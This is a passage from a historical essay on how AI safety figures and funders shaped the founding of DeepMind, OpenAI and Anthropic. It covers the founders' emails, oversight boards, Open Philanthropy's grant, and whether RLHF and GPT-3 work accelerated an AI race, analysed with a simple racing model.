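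In this account, the founders gave up money of their own to get safety terms. The LessWrong *Book review* gives less flattering reasons for the sale. It says that Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and chose Google over Musk mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Both accounts could be true, since Google may have been both the best-equipped buyer and the one willing to agree to safety terms. But the review's reasons make it less certain that safety decided the sale.

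Mallaby estimates that the sale to Google brought DeepMind about $10 billion in research spending over the next decade. The money made a careful lab much stronger. But the sale also gave anyone who distrusted Google a reason to distrust DeepMind, however careful Hassabis was.

### The oversight board

The oversight board held its first meeting on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Hassabis had invited Musk to join, partly to avoid hard feelings about the sale. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended.

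The timing was bad because Musk and Page had quarrelled about the future a few weeks earlier, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. Page thought that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete, and that the best would win. Musk said that this would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Their disagreement was very close to enmity as defined in the racing model, because Musk was afraid of an accident but also disliked the future that Page would have counted as a success.

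Four months after the board met, Musk was a co-chair of OpenAI and Hoffman was one of its backers. Mallaby writes that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and used what they heard to double-cross Hassabis, which is how it looked from Hassabis's side. But Metz and colleagues trace Musk's decision to his quarrel with Page and his anger at losing DeepMind, both of which came before the meeting.

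Whatever Musk's motives, the board could hardly continue, because DeepMind would have had to brief a rival's backers on its plans, and Google would have had to allow it. The board lapsed, and Millicosm's *Book Review* calls the arrangement "a complete failure".

The choice of members made such a failure likely. DeepMind wanted overseers who took AGI seriously and didn't depend on Google, but few people fit that description in 2015, and some of them were rich enough to start their own lab. A board of academics and former judges would have been less likely to compete with DeepMind, but perhaps easier for Google to ignore. It isn't clear what even Musk's board could have done if Google had overruled it.

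Of DeepMind's leaders, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, but the LessWrong *Book review* judges that he lacked the political skill to get it. Hassabis also clashed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, around 2017. Talks about a more independent legal structure continued until 2021 and failed. Millicosm's reviewer says DeepMind now sells military technology to the government, which would mean the ban on military use has also failed, but doesn't specify the contracts.

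After that, much of the protection depended on Hassabis's personal influence inside Google. On 5 August 2026 he gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Semafor, *Google DeepMind boss steps down*, 2026). He had been handing over daily control of Google's main AI models for at least a year (Albergotti, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). Albergotti lists preventing catastrophic harm from AI among Hassabis's passions, and quotes no one who thinks he was forced out. But one Google executive told Albergotti that people inside the company expect the change to speed up AI development. A founder's good intentions protect a lab only while the founder can act on them, and they are harder to pass on than a written rule.

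### Would DeepMind have found other money?

The title of a WIRED article says Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky launched the AI revolution. That is too strong, because Hinton's 2012 result owed nothing to either man. A more modest claim is that DeepMind would not have existed without the introduction.

There is decent evidence that money was scarce. When Hassabis pitched his plan to solve intelligence to a few venture capitalists in 2010, "people were quite confused," he recalled in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell 2026). Most of this evidence comes from Hassabis or his biographer, and founders may overstate how few people believed in them. But it fits with the low interest in AI before 2012 and with Thiel's taste for investments that others thought absurd.

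Neuron Makers, an online history, lists another early backer of DeepMind, Horizons Ventures, the firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. This is weak evidence, since the history is unsigned and doesn't show that Horizons would have invested before Thiel did. Cautious investors often follow a famous one.

Hassabis's persistence matters more. He had planned well in advance to approach Thiel, and Legg already moved in the same circles, so they might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky. DeepMind's founding therefore depended less on Yudkowsky's introduction than on Thiel, and less on Thiel than on the whole network that brought Legg, Thiel and later Tallinn together.

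The scarcity also ended within about two years of the party, when Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid tens of millions of dollars for a team of three, and Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind. If Thiel had said no and nobody else had stepped in, Hassabis and Legg could probably have raised money in 2013, or taken jobs at one of those companies. The introduction most likely gave them a head start of two or three years, in which they hired a team and built the Atari system that impressed Page.

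That head start also gave the founders bargaining power. If they had joined Google as employees in 2013, they could not have demanded an oversight board or a ban on military use. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted on both conditions, so the caution in the deal came from the people the community had helped, not from the investors it had found for them.

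## Was OpenAI founded to prevent a race or to win one?

OpenAI's founders planned to prevent a monopoly on AGI by winning the race to build it. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and the founders feared that Google would build AGI alone and keep control of it. In their emails from 2015 to 2018, they discussed safety, but they wrote far more often about hiring, computing power and DeepMind.

The emails became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, combines the court exhibits with emails that OpenAI released in its own defence. Each side had reasons to choose the emails it did, and some passages are redacted. Still, the founders wrote these emails years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of motive than what the founders have said since.

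### Altman's argument for another lab

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Musk whether it should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The message, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court's copy, has only six sentences, but they contain most of the case for founding OpenAI:

1. Humanity will almost certainly not stop developing AI.
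2. Somebody will therefore build it, and it matters who does so first.
3. It would be good if that were someone other than Google.
4. Y Combinator could start a serious competitor, because it could hire many of the fifty or so best people.
5. The competitor would be a better owner, because a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would still earn start-up money if it worked.

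Altman added that the project would obey all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

He gave no reason for thinking that nobody can stop AI. Even if he was right, people may be able to delay it, and his argument leaves out that possibility. A new lab that hired the best researchers and published its results might shorten whatever time the world had before AI arrived.

Altman also did not explain what was wrong with Google. He may have thought that Google would be careless, or that it would end up with too much power even if it was careful. Only the second fear counts as enmity in the racing model.

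Altman also left out how Google would react to a competitor. In the racing model, that reaction can make disaster much more likely. Suppose Google is alone and takes full precautions, and a would-be founder has an enmity of 0.8, so a safe win by Google is worth only 0.2 to him. He starts a lab, Google comes to feel the same way about him, and neither lab knows how capable it is. With μ at 1, both labs choose a safety level of 0.625. The founder's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.375, so he is right, by his own values, to start the lab. But the chance of disaster rises from zero to 37.5%, and someone who doesn't care who wins is much worse off.

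A new lab adds less risk if Google already has competitors. With three labs racing at the same level of enmity, a fourth raises the chance of disaster from 58% to 69%. Altman's message mentions only Google, although Facebook and Baidu were also spending heavily on AI by then.

### The letter that could wait

Musk replied to Altman within two hours that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". On 24 June Altman sent him a fuller plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* also reproduces. Seven to ten people would begin work in a spare building in Mountain View, California. Their mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". The plan therefore made both safety and being first part of the lab's purpose.

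A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Three of their names are redacted in the court's copy, but the compiled archive gives all five: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman wanted to spread the power of AGI widely, but his plan left the hard decisions about it to these five rich men. Before OpenAI had a name, he wanted Moskovitz, the safety community's largest donor, as an overseer.

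The last point of the plan was a public letter on regulating AI. Altman thought it best to wait until the lab was running, then publish the letter with a note saying he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off it and expected more people to support it once it was out.

There is an innocent explanation for the delay. Someone who runs an AI lab may be taken more seriously on regulation than someone who only invests in start-ups, and rules proposed by a developer are harder to dismiss as hostility to technology. But the order mattered, because Altman's case for a new lab began from the claim that nobody could stop AI, and campaigning for regulation was one of the few ways to find out how far governments could restrain it. He put off the campaign until after he had acted on that claim, when he would also have a lab of his own and an interest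 in rules that it could accept.

"Agree on all," Musk replied that night, seven weeks before he attended the first meeting of DeepMind's oversight board. He had therefore already agreed to a plan for a rival when he went, which supports Hassabis's complaint that Musk double-crossed him. The date also makes it less likely that Musk's quarrel with Larry Page explains OpenAI. The quarrel may have made him more determined, but it took place only a few weeks before the board met, when he had probably already accepted Altman's plan.

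### Did OpenAI come out of Puerto Rico?

Yudkowsky gives a different account of OpenAI's origins. In a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, he recalls a conference about what to do about "the looming risk of AI disaster" and says that OpenAI came out of it. He doesn't name the conference, but he places his reaction in 2015, so he most likely means the one the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January that year.

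The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how friendly relations still were. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee, alongside professors and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the conference. Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Legg and Yudkowsky joined the panel. The organisers kept the press out and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission.

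According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI circulated at the conference. The letter and a longer list of priorities called for research that would help people gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers. Neither document set a limit on the pace of AI development or assigned any group to build AGI.

Some of the evidence does favour Yudkowsky. The conference photograph shows Musk, his aide Sam Teller and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. Within a year, Musk was OpenAI's co-chair and Sutskever led its research. Paul Christiano, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, also appears in the photograph. The afternoons were free for walks and talks on the beach, so people had plenty of time for unrecorded conversations.

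But Altman, who proposed the lab, wasn't there. The list of participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) doesn't include him, Greg Brockman, or Dario Amodei. Nearly five months later, Altman presented the idea to Musk as something he had been considering himself, and Musk's reply doesn't read as if he had already planned a lab. By then, Musk had also been worried about DeepMind for years and had tried to buy it.

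Some months before the launch, Altman invited people to a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting an AI research organisation. The guests included Musk, Brockman, Sutskever, Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah, another researcher interested in safety. Three of these six had been at the Puerto Rico conference. The conference probably helped future colleagues get to know one another, but the decision to found a lab came later and mostly from elsewhere.

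Yudkowsky may have influenced that decision more than the conference did. Altman has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to a profile in DT Next. It is hard to tell how serious Altman was, because he also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. If Altman meant it, Yudkowsky helped to cause OpenAI's launch, which he considers a catastrophe, by persuading people that AGI mattered.

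### Is the danger that the wrong people will own AGI?

OpenAI's founders had a reasonable case for spreading AI widely. If AGI gives its owner enormous power, a single owner is dangerous, even a well-meaning one. In March 2016, while preparing answers for *Wired*, Brockman wrote that many agents of about the same ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". The founders chose a non-profit so that no shareholder could demand a return. Altman also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Nineteen days before the launch, Brockman told Musk he wanted to shift the discussion "towards being about humanity winning", rather than any one company.

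Yudkowsky thinks this case addresses the wrong problem. In the same recollection, he says the difficulty is that "nobody knows how to build the thing", meaning an AI that reliably does what its makers want, rather than that "secret elites" might get AI. Owners of AI can check each other's power only if each controls their own AI. If none of them can, distributing the technology gives more people the chance to cause the same disaster. He has said that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that it outweighs anything else the people behind it have done. He also blames Musk for wrecking the cooperation starting to form among people working on AI.

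The founders heard the objection to openness almost at once. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email from someone whose name is blacked out. The sender argued that giving AI away could increase the danger, and pointed to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay Scott Alexander had published six days after the launch. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup."

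So within a month of the launch the founders had privately accepted much of the case against openness. Sutskever still thought OpenAI should share everything for the time being, but the reason he gave was that it helped with recruitment. Brockman conceded to *Wired* that OpenAI might one day hold back dangerous research, which was more candid than the lab's publicity. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that a lab that couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing might be "making things worse", because Google could copy its advances for free and run them on bigger computers.

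Yudkowsky's criticism of openness is sound, but it doesn't show that the founders' worry was foolish, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly would still be alarming in the hands of a tyrant. His verdict on OpenAI's launch is harder to assess than his reason for it, because OpenAI became less open. The launch did the damage he describes only if it deprived the world of time or cooperation that would otherwise have lasted. Others in his community, including Alexander, think less careful companies would have led instead.

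### "Whipped by Deepmind"

The emails do support Yudkowsky's complaint about cooperation. On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" the next day to everyone at OpenAI, and that it was cornering people at the field's main conference. Although this was hearsay, he responded by proposing to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote in an email that OpenAI had offered its founding researchers $175,000, raised everyone's pay by $100,000 the day after the launch, and asked each of them to promise to ignore other offers.

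That afternoon Musk congratulated the new staff. Their rivals had far more people and money, he wrote, but "we have right on our side". A belief like this makes it easier for people to accept low pay, and one researcher had turned down an unwritten offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. It also makes losing much worse, because a win by the other lab is then a moral defeat as well as a commercial one.

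By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He called DeepMind's outlook a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He put the chance that DeepMind would build the deep mind it was named for within two or three years at more than 10%. He wanted OpenAI to move urgently, hire better people, and produce a striking result within nine months.

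Musk may well have thought that DeepMind would be careless, but in these messages he wrote about his fear that it would win and then rule. In the racing model, that fear counts as enmity.

Suspicion also made friendly acts look hostile. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for discussing the effects of AI on society, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman may have been right about the motive. But if a founder saw even a joint forum as an attempt to compete, belonging to the same community wasn't doing much to reduce hostility.

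### From a non-profit to a fight over control

Within two years, competing with Google required more money than a non-profit could easily raise. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to produce the best AI results every year, gain an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and go from 600 to 5,000 of the specialised chips that train AI. He thought that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and said that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed, and suggested that OpenAI change from a non-profit to a for-profit in 2018 and then, at a date he did not give, become a government project.

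The negotiation over the for-profit company soon became a negotiation over who would control AGI. In a timeline written for its defence, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk's own email of 13 September 2017 is less extreme. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen members.

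Sutskever and Brockman did not believe Musk would let his control shrink. On 20 September they wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They told Altman that they hadn't been able to trust his judgement throughout the process, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and threatened to stop funding the lab.

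This letter is some of the best evidence that the founders meant what they said about power, because two of them risked losing their main backer over it. But those two also admitted that the prospect of money two or three years away had kept them from raising the matter sooner. The founders had started the lab because they couldn't trust Hassabis with AGI, and now they couldn't fully trust one another with it. OpenAI's structure had not settled who should own AGI, and OpenAI itself was now another possible owner to worry about.

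Brockman made the clearest statement against racing in an email on 31 January 2018, after Musk had declared OpenAI "on a path of certain failure" against Google. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote. He said OpenAI was trying to build safe AGI and would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", an idea that OpenAI made a public promise in its Charter that April. He wanted more work on safety and on staying a non-profit. But in the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre, and growth from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He seems to have hoped, as DeepMind's founders had before him, to be far enough ahead that the last stretch would not be a race. He also expected OpenAI to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

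Musk left the board the following month. According to his former colleagues (OpenAI, 2024), he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He started xAI in 2023, so the quarrel among people who feared a single winner eventually led to another competitor.

### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose by taking billions from Microsoft and building a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports.

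The trial mostly brought a larger audience to what the emails had already shown about the founders' motives. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* concludes from the testimony and documents that OpenAI's leaders started out fearing a Google monopoly and were soon consumed by power struggles. Its main examples from the early years are the letter about dictatorship and Musk's attempt to fold OpenAI into Tesla, both public since 2024. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked Axios, "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" He had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference eleven years earlier.

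Aguirre answered that power drives the race, and much of what came out at the trial fits that view. But people can also fight over control of a project because they believe in it. Someone who thinks AGI will decide the future has more reason to care who runs the lab than someone who wants a salary. The fights over control are good evidence that the founders' ideals failed to restrain them, but weaker evidence that the founders had no ideals.

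The court did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for at most two hours and found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. They made no finding on whether the founders had created a charitable trust or broken one. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

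Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle there, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal to that court in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. In the case about OpenAI's purpose, it reported only Musk's promise to appeal.

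### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

The safety community's largest direct contribution to OpenAI came more than a year after the launch. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. The grant cannot have caused OpenAI's founding, but it was roughly a fifth of the money the non-profit raised. OpenAI has said that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk, who had talked of a $1 billion commitment, and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

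Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the decision. Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with one of the few companies or non-profits trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fits. It expected much safety research to happen at such labs, where safety could also gain respectability. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend.

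Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, so Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It also hoped that different starting assumptions would lead to useful arguments.

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, even though most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy accepted this because it was paying for influence. By its own account, the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what the money would fund.

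Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. People with relevant expertise were scarce in 2017, but Open Philanthropy's judgement that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI.

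Soon after the announcement, Hoffman (2017) made a different criticism in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money badly enough to sell a board seat for it, then it was also getting the endorsement of the best-known funder in AI safety. That endorsement could help OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have hesitated to join a lab that was pushing AI forward.

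Years later, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier and created its for-profit arm sooner, or the other donors would have given more. On that view, the grant delayed OpenAI's commercial turn a little.

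Another commenter compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a result that would win over big investors. The $30 million grant would buy thirty draws, which matter a great deal to a lab with no other money and less to one with plenty. A lab with $105 million has a 65% chance of at least one such result, and another $30 million raises that to 74%. The 1% is invented, and someone who had sat on the board of another AI lab objected that investors respond to a good story and smaller successes along the way. Neither of them could show how much of OpenAI's later success depended on the grant.

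There is little record of what Karnofsky did with the board seat. The commenter who had talked to him said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and pushed the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to prove what difference one director makes. The emails show that in September 2017 Altman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. The founders dropped the for-profit plan that month, mainly because their talks with Musk had collapsed. In March 2019, with a year of the grant still to run, OpenAI announced a for-profit company anyway.

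## Did Anthropic's founders slow the race or speed it up?

While Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board to argue for safety, his future brother-in-law Dario Amodei was running much of the lab's research. Around the end of 2020, Amodei and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. By then they had helped turn language models into what many researchers saw as the fastest route to AGI, which probably sped up the race. Estimates of the speedup range from a few days to a few years, partly because people are measuring different things.

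### Learning from human feedback

Programmers often train an AI agent by giving it a score to maximise. An Atari game comes with a score, but it is hard to write one for scrambling an egg or doing a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people judge the behaviour instead:

1. The agent tries things out, and a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
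2. The person picks the better clip, which takes a few seconds.
3. A second neural network learns to give the clips scores that fit the person's choices.
4. The agent trains to get high scores from this second network, which produces new clips to compare.

The second network scores clips much as a rating system scores chess players. If it gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). A clip one point ahead should win about 73% of comparisons, and a clip two points ahead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

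A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of one person's time. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, which made it practical to use the method on large systems. Christiano and his co-authors presented the method as a step towards solving a problem that Bostrom and others had raised, that a machine's objectives may not match ours.

Two of the six authors, Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. Two others, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, were then at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. So safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were writing a paper together in the same year that OpenAI's leaders were planning how to overtake DeepMind.

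### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Amodei wanted to give feedback to something more interesting than a simulated robot. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that he wanted a language model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. His team worked with that of Alec Radford, who had built OpenAI's first GPT, a program that learns by predicting the next word of a text, to train larger and larger versions.

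The result was GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the model could write coherent paragraphs and do some translating and summarising, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI feared malicious uses, so it released a much smaller model and withheld the full one. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a founder of Anthropic, helped to delay the full release by about nine months.

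In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how predictably such models improve. They measured a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next word. As long as text and computing power didn't run short, the loss followed

L = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion takes nearly seven doublings, which should cut it by about 30%. The shape of the network hardly mattered.

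Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as much text. They saw no sign of the trend levelling off at the largest sizes they tried, so a company could estimate what a much bigger model would achieve before paying to train it.

OpenAI soon built one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 in May, with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Training it took several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a record of a discussion among researchers, reports that participants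 found it remarkable that this ability came merely from a larger model and more text.

| Work | Date | Future founders of Anthropic involved |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Dario Amodei, who co-led the team; Jack Clark, on its release |
| Scaling laws | January 2020 | Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the research; Tom Brown; Dario Amodei, who guided it |
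| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, its first two authors; Dario Amodei, who co-led the team |

Safety work and capabilities work were hard to separate at OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper thanks Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the company's leading safety researchers, for early discussions about scaling language models.

### Scale fast, release late

OpenAI had warned that people could misuse GPT-2, and a larger model would be more dangerous. According to Hao, Amodei still argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He reasoned that if the lab got far enough ahead, it would have time to make the model safe before a careless competitor had one as good.

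Microsoft was about to provide a supercomputer with ten thousand of the most powerful chips for training AI, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. At the time, researchers considered a model large if training it took a few dozen. Some of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and others wanted to scale up in smaller steps. But Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible. OpenAI might therefore have built something like GPT-3 even without the safety argument, though perhaps later or smaller.

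DeepMind's founders and Brockman had hoped for the same thing. But a lead has to last long enough to be useful, and OpenAI gave much of its lead away within months. It published the scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May, and in June it launched an API that let outside programmers use the model. Amodei had not intended such a quick release and apparently felt that Altman had misled him. He had less excuse for the two papers, since his own teams wrote them.

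Hao describes how researchers elsewhere reacted to GPT-3:

- At Google, Jeff Dean, the head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them.
- At DeepMind, managers put more resources into language models. Irving had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, and soon afterwards he circulated a memo in favour of scaling them up.
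- At Facebook, now Meta, researchers asked for similar resources. Their leaders weren't interested, so the researchers put together what computing power they could find.
- In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research without dropping other projects.

GPT-3 therefore persuaded many researchers but few of the executives who controlled the money. Most of the money came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after Amodei's group had left. ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, so the group bears some responsibility for what followed, but shares it with the people who chose to turn the model into a product for everyone.

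Irving's memo counts against the hope that friendships between labs will slow them down. He was a safety researcher moving between two labs that shared a community, and he brought the case for building bigger models with him.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

In a 2025 essay against Anthropic's founders, Remmelt Ellen says that they acted as "moderate accelerationists". He says they worried about safety and tried to delay releases, but repeatedly chose to speed AI up and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. Ellen has supported teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, and his essay draws heavily on Hao's book. He admits that it is "not a balanced analysis" and skips many nuances. He also grants that Sutskever officially directed the scaling at OpenAI and that Radford, who was not part of the safety community, co-led Amodei's team.

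Ellen's main charge is that nobody else was about to do what Amodei's team did. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind GPT, but had not scaled it up in the same way. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a project without a clear idea of the product. Amodei's work may also have kept OpenAI in business. Microsoft's executives were ready to invest in 2019, but Bill Gates resisted until he saw an improved GPT-2 that April. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

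The best reply comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which lists models of 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters that other groups built after GPT-2. The largest was about eleven times the size of GPT-2 and came little more than a year later. At that pace, somebody would have reached the size of GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI did. This estimate is rough, because some of those groups may have been reacting to GPT-2, and a research model isn't a product. But Ellen goes too far when he says that only Amodei and his collaborators were scaling Transformers massively. It is fairer to say that nobody else was ready to increase model size tenfold in one step.

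Ellen also rejects the idea that scaling first would let careful people make AI safe. In his view, human feedback made models polite rather than safe, and customers and regulators would have forced companies to make them polite anyway. He thinks the involvement of safety researchers made things worse by making the project look responsible. He argues that if Meta had scaled up GPT instead, everyone could have seen that it was reckless. He contrasts Amodei's circle with Timnit Gebru, a critic of large language models who lost her job at Google over a paper about when such models become too big.

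One commenter answered that keeping worried people out of the labs mainly changes who does the work and only slightly affects its speed. He asked how much time the world would have to gain to justify leaving the most advanced AI to people who don't care about the danger. Ellen asked him what difference the worried people's concern had made in this case. He conceded that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped things up with no direct safety benefit, though he still thought it was better to have had it early. He also accepted that Anthropic's leaders had brought advanced AI significantly closer, and defended only ordinary employees, because each has a tiny effect on speed.

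The two men disagree about whether research can make AI safe. The commenter thinks it can, through practical work on real systems, so it matters a great deal that careful people have access to the best ones. Ellen thinks that nobody can keep a fully autonomous AI under control for long, however good the research. If Ellen is right, a safety team at the frontier achieves almost nothing, and any speed-up is a pure loss. Little in the history of GPT-3 could settle that disagreement.

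An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 rejected the whole essay. He said that many of its facts were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He gave no detailed response because, he said, he had no time and much of what he knew was not public. His objection is a good reason to be careful with Hao's account of people's motives, but it does little to weaken the parts of the case that rest on published papers.

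Ellen's remaining charges concern Anthropic's lobbying, its military contracts and its board. These have more to do with whether the company deserves trust than with how much it sped up AI.

### Days, weeks or years?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a better defence than GPT-3. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that researchers can't study the harder problems of alignment until they have built the basic solution and seen where it fails. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need the same ingredients.

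Christiano argued that training models with human feedback did not yet matter much commercially, because a company could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers. He added that if human feedback proved necessary, someone else would have developed it. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days and put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten.

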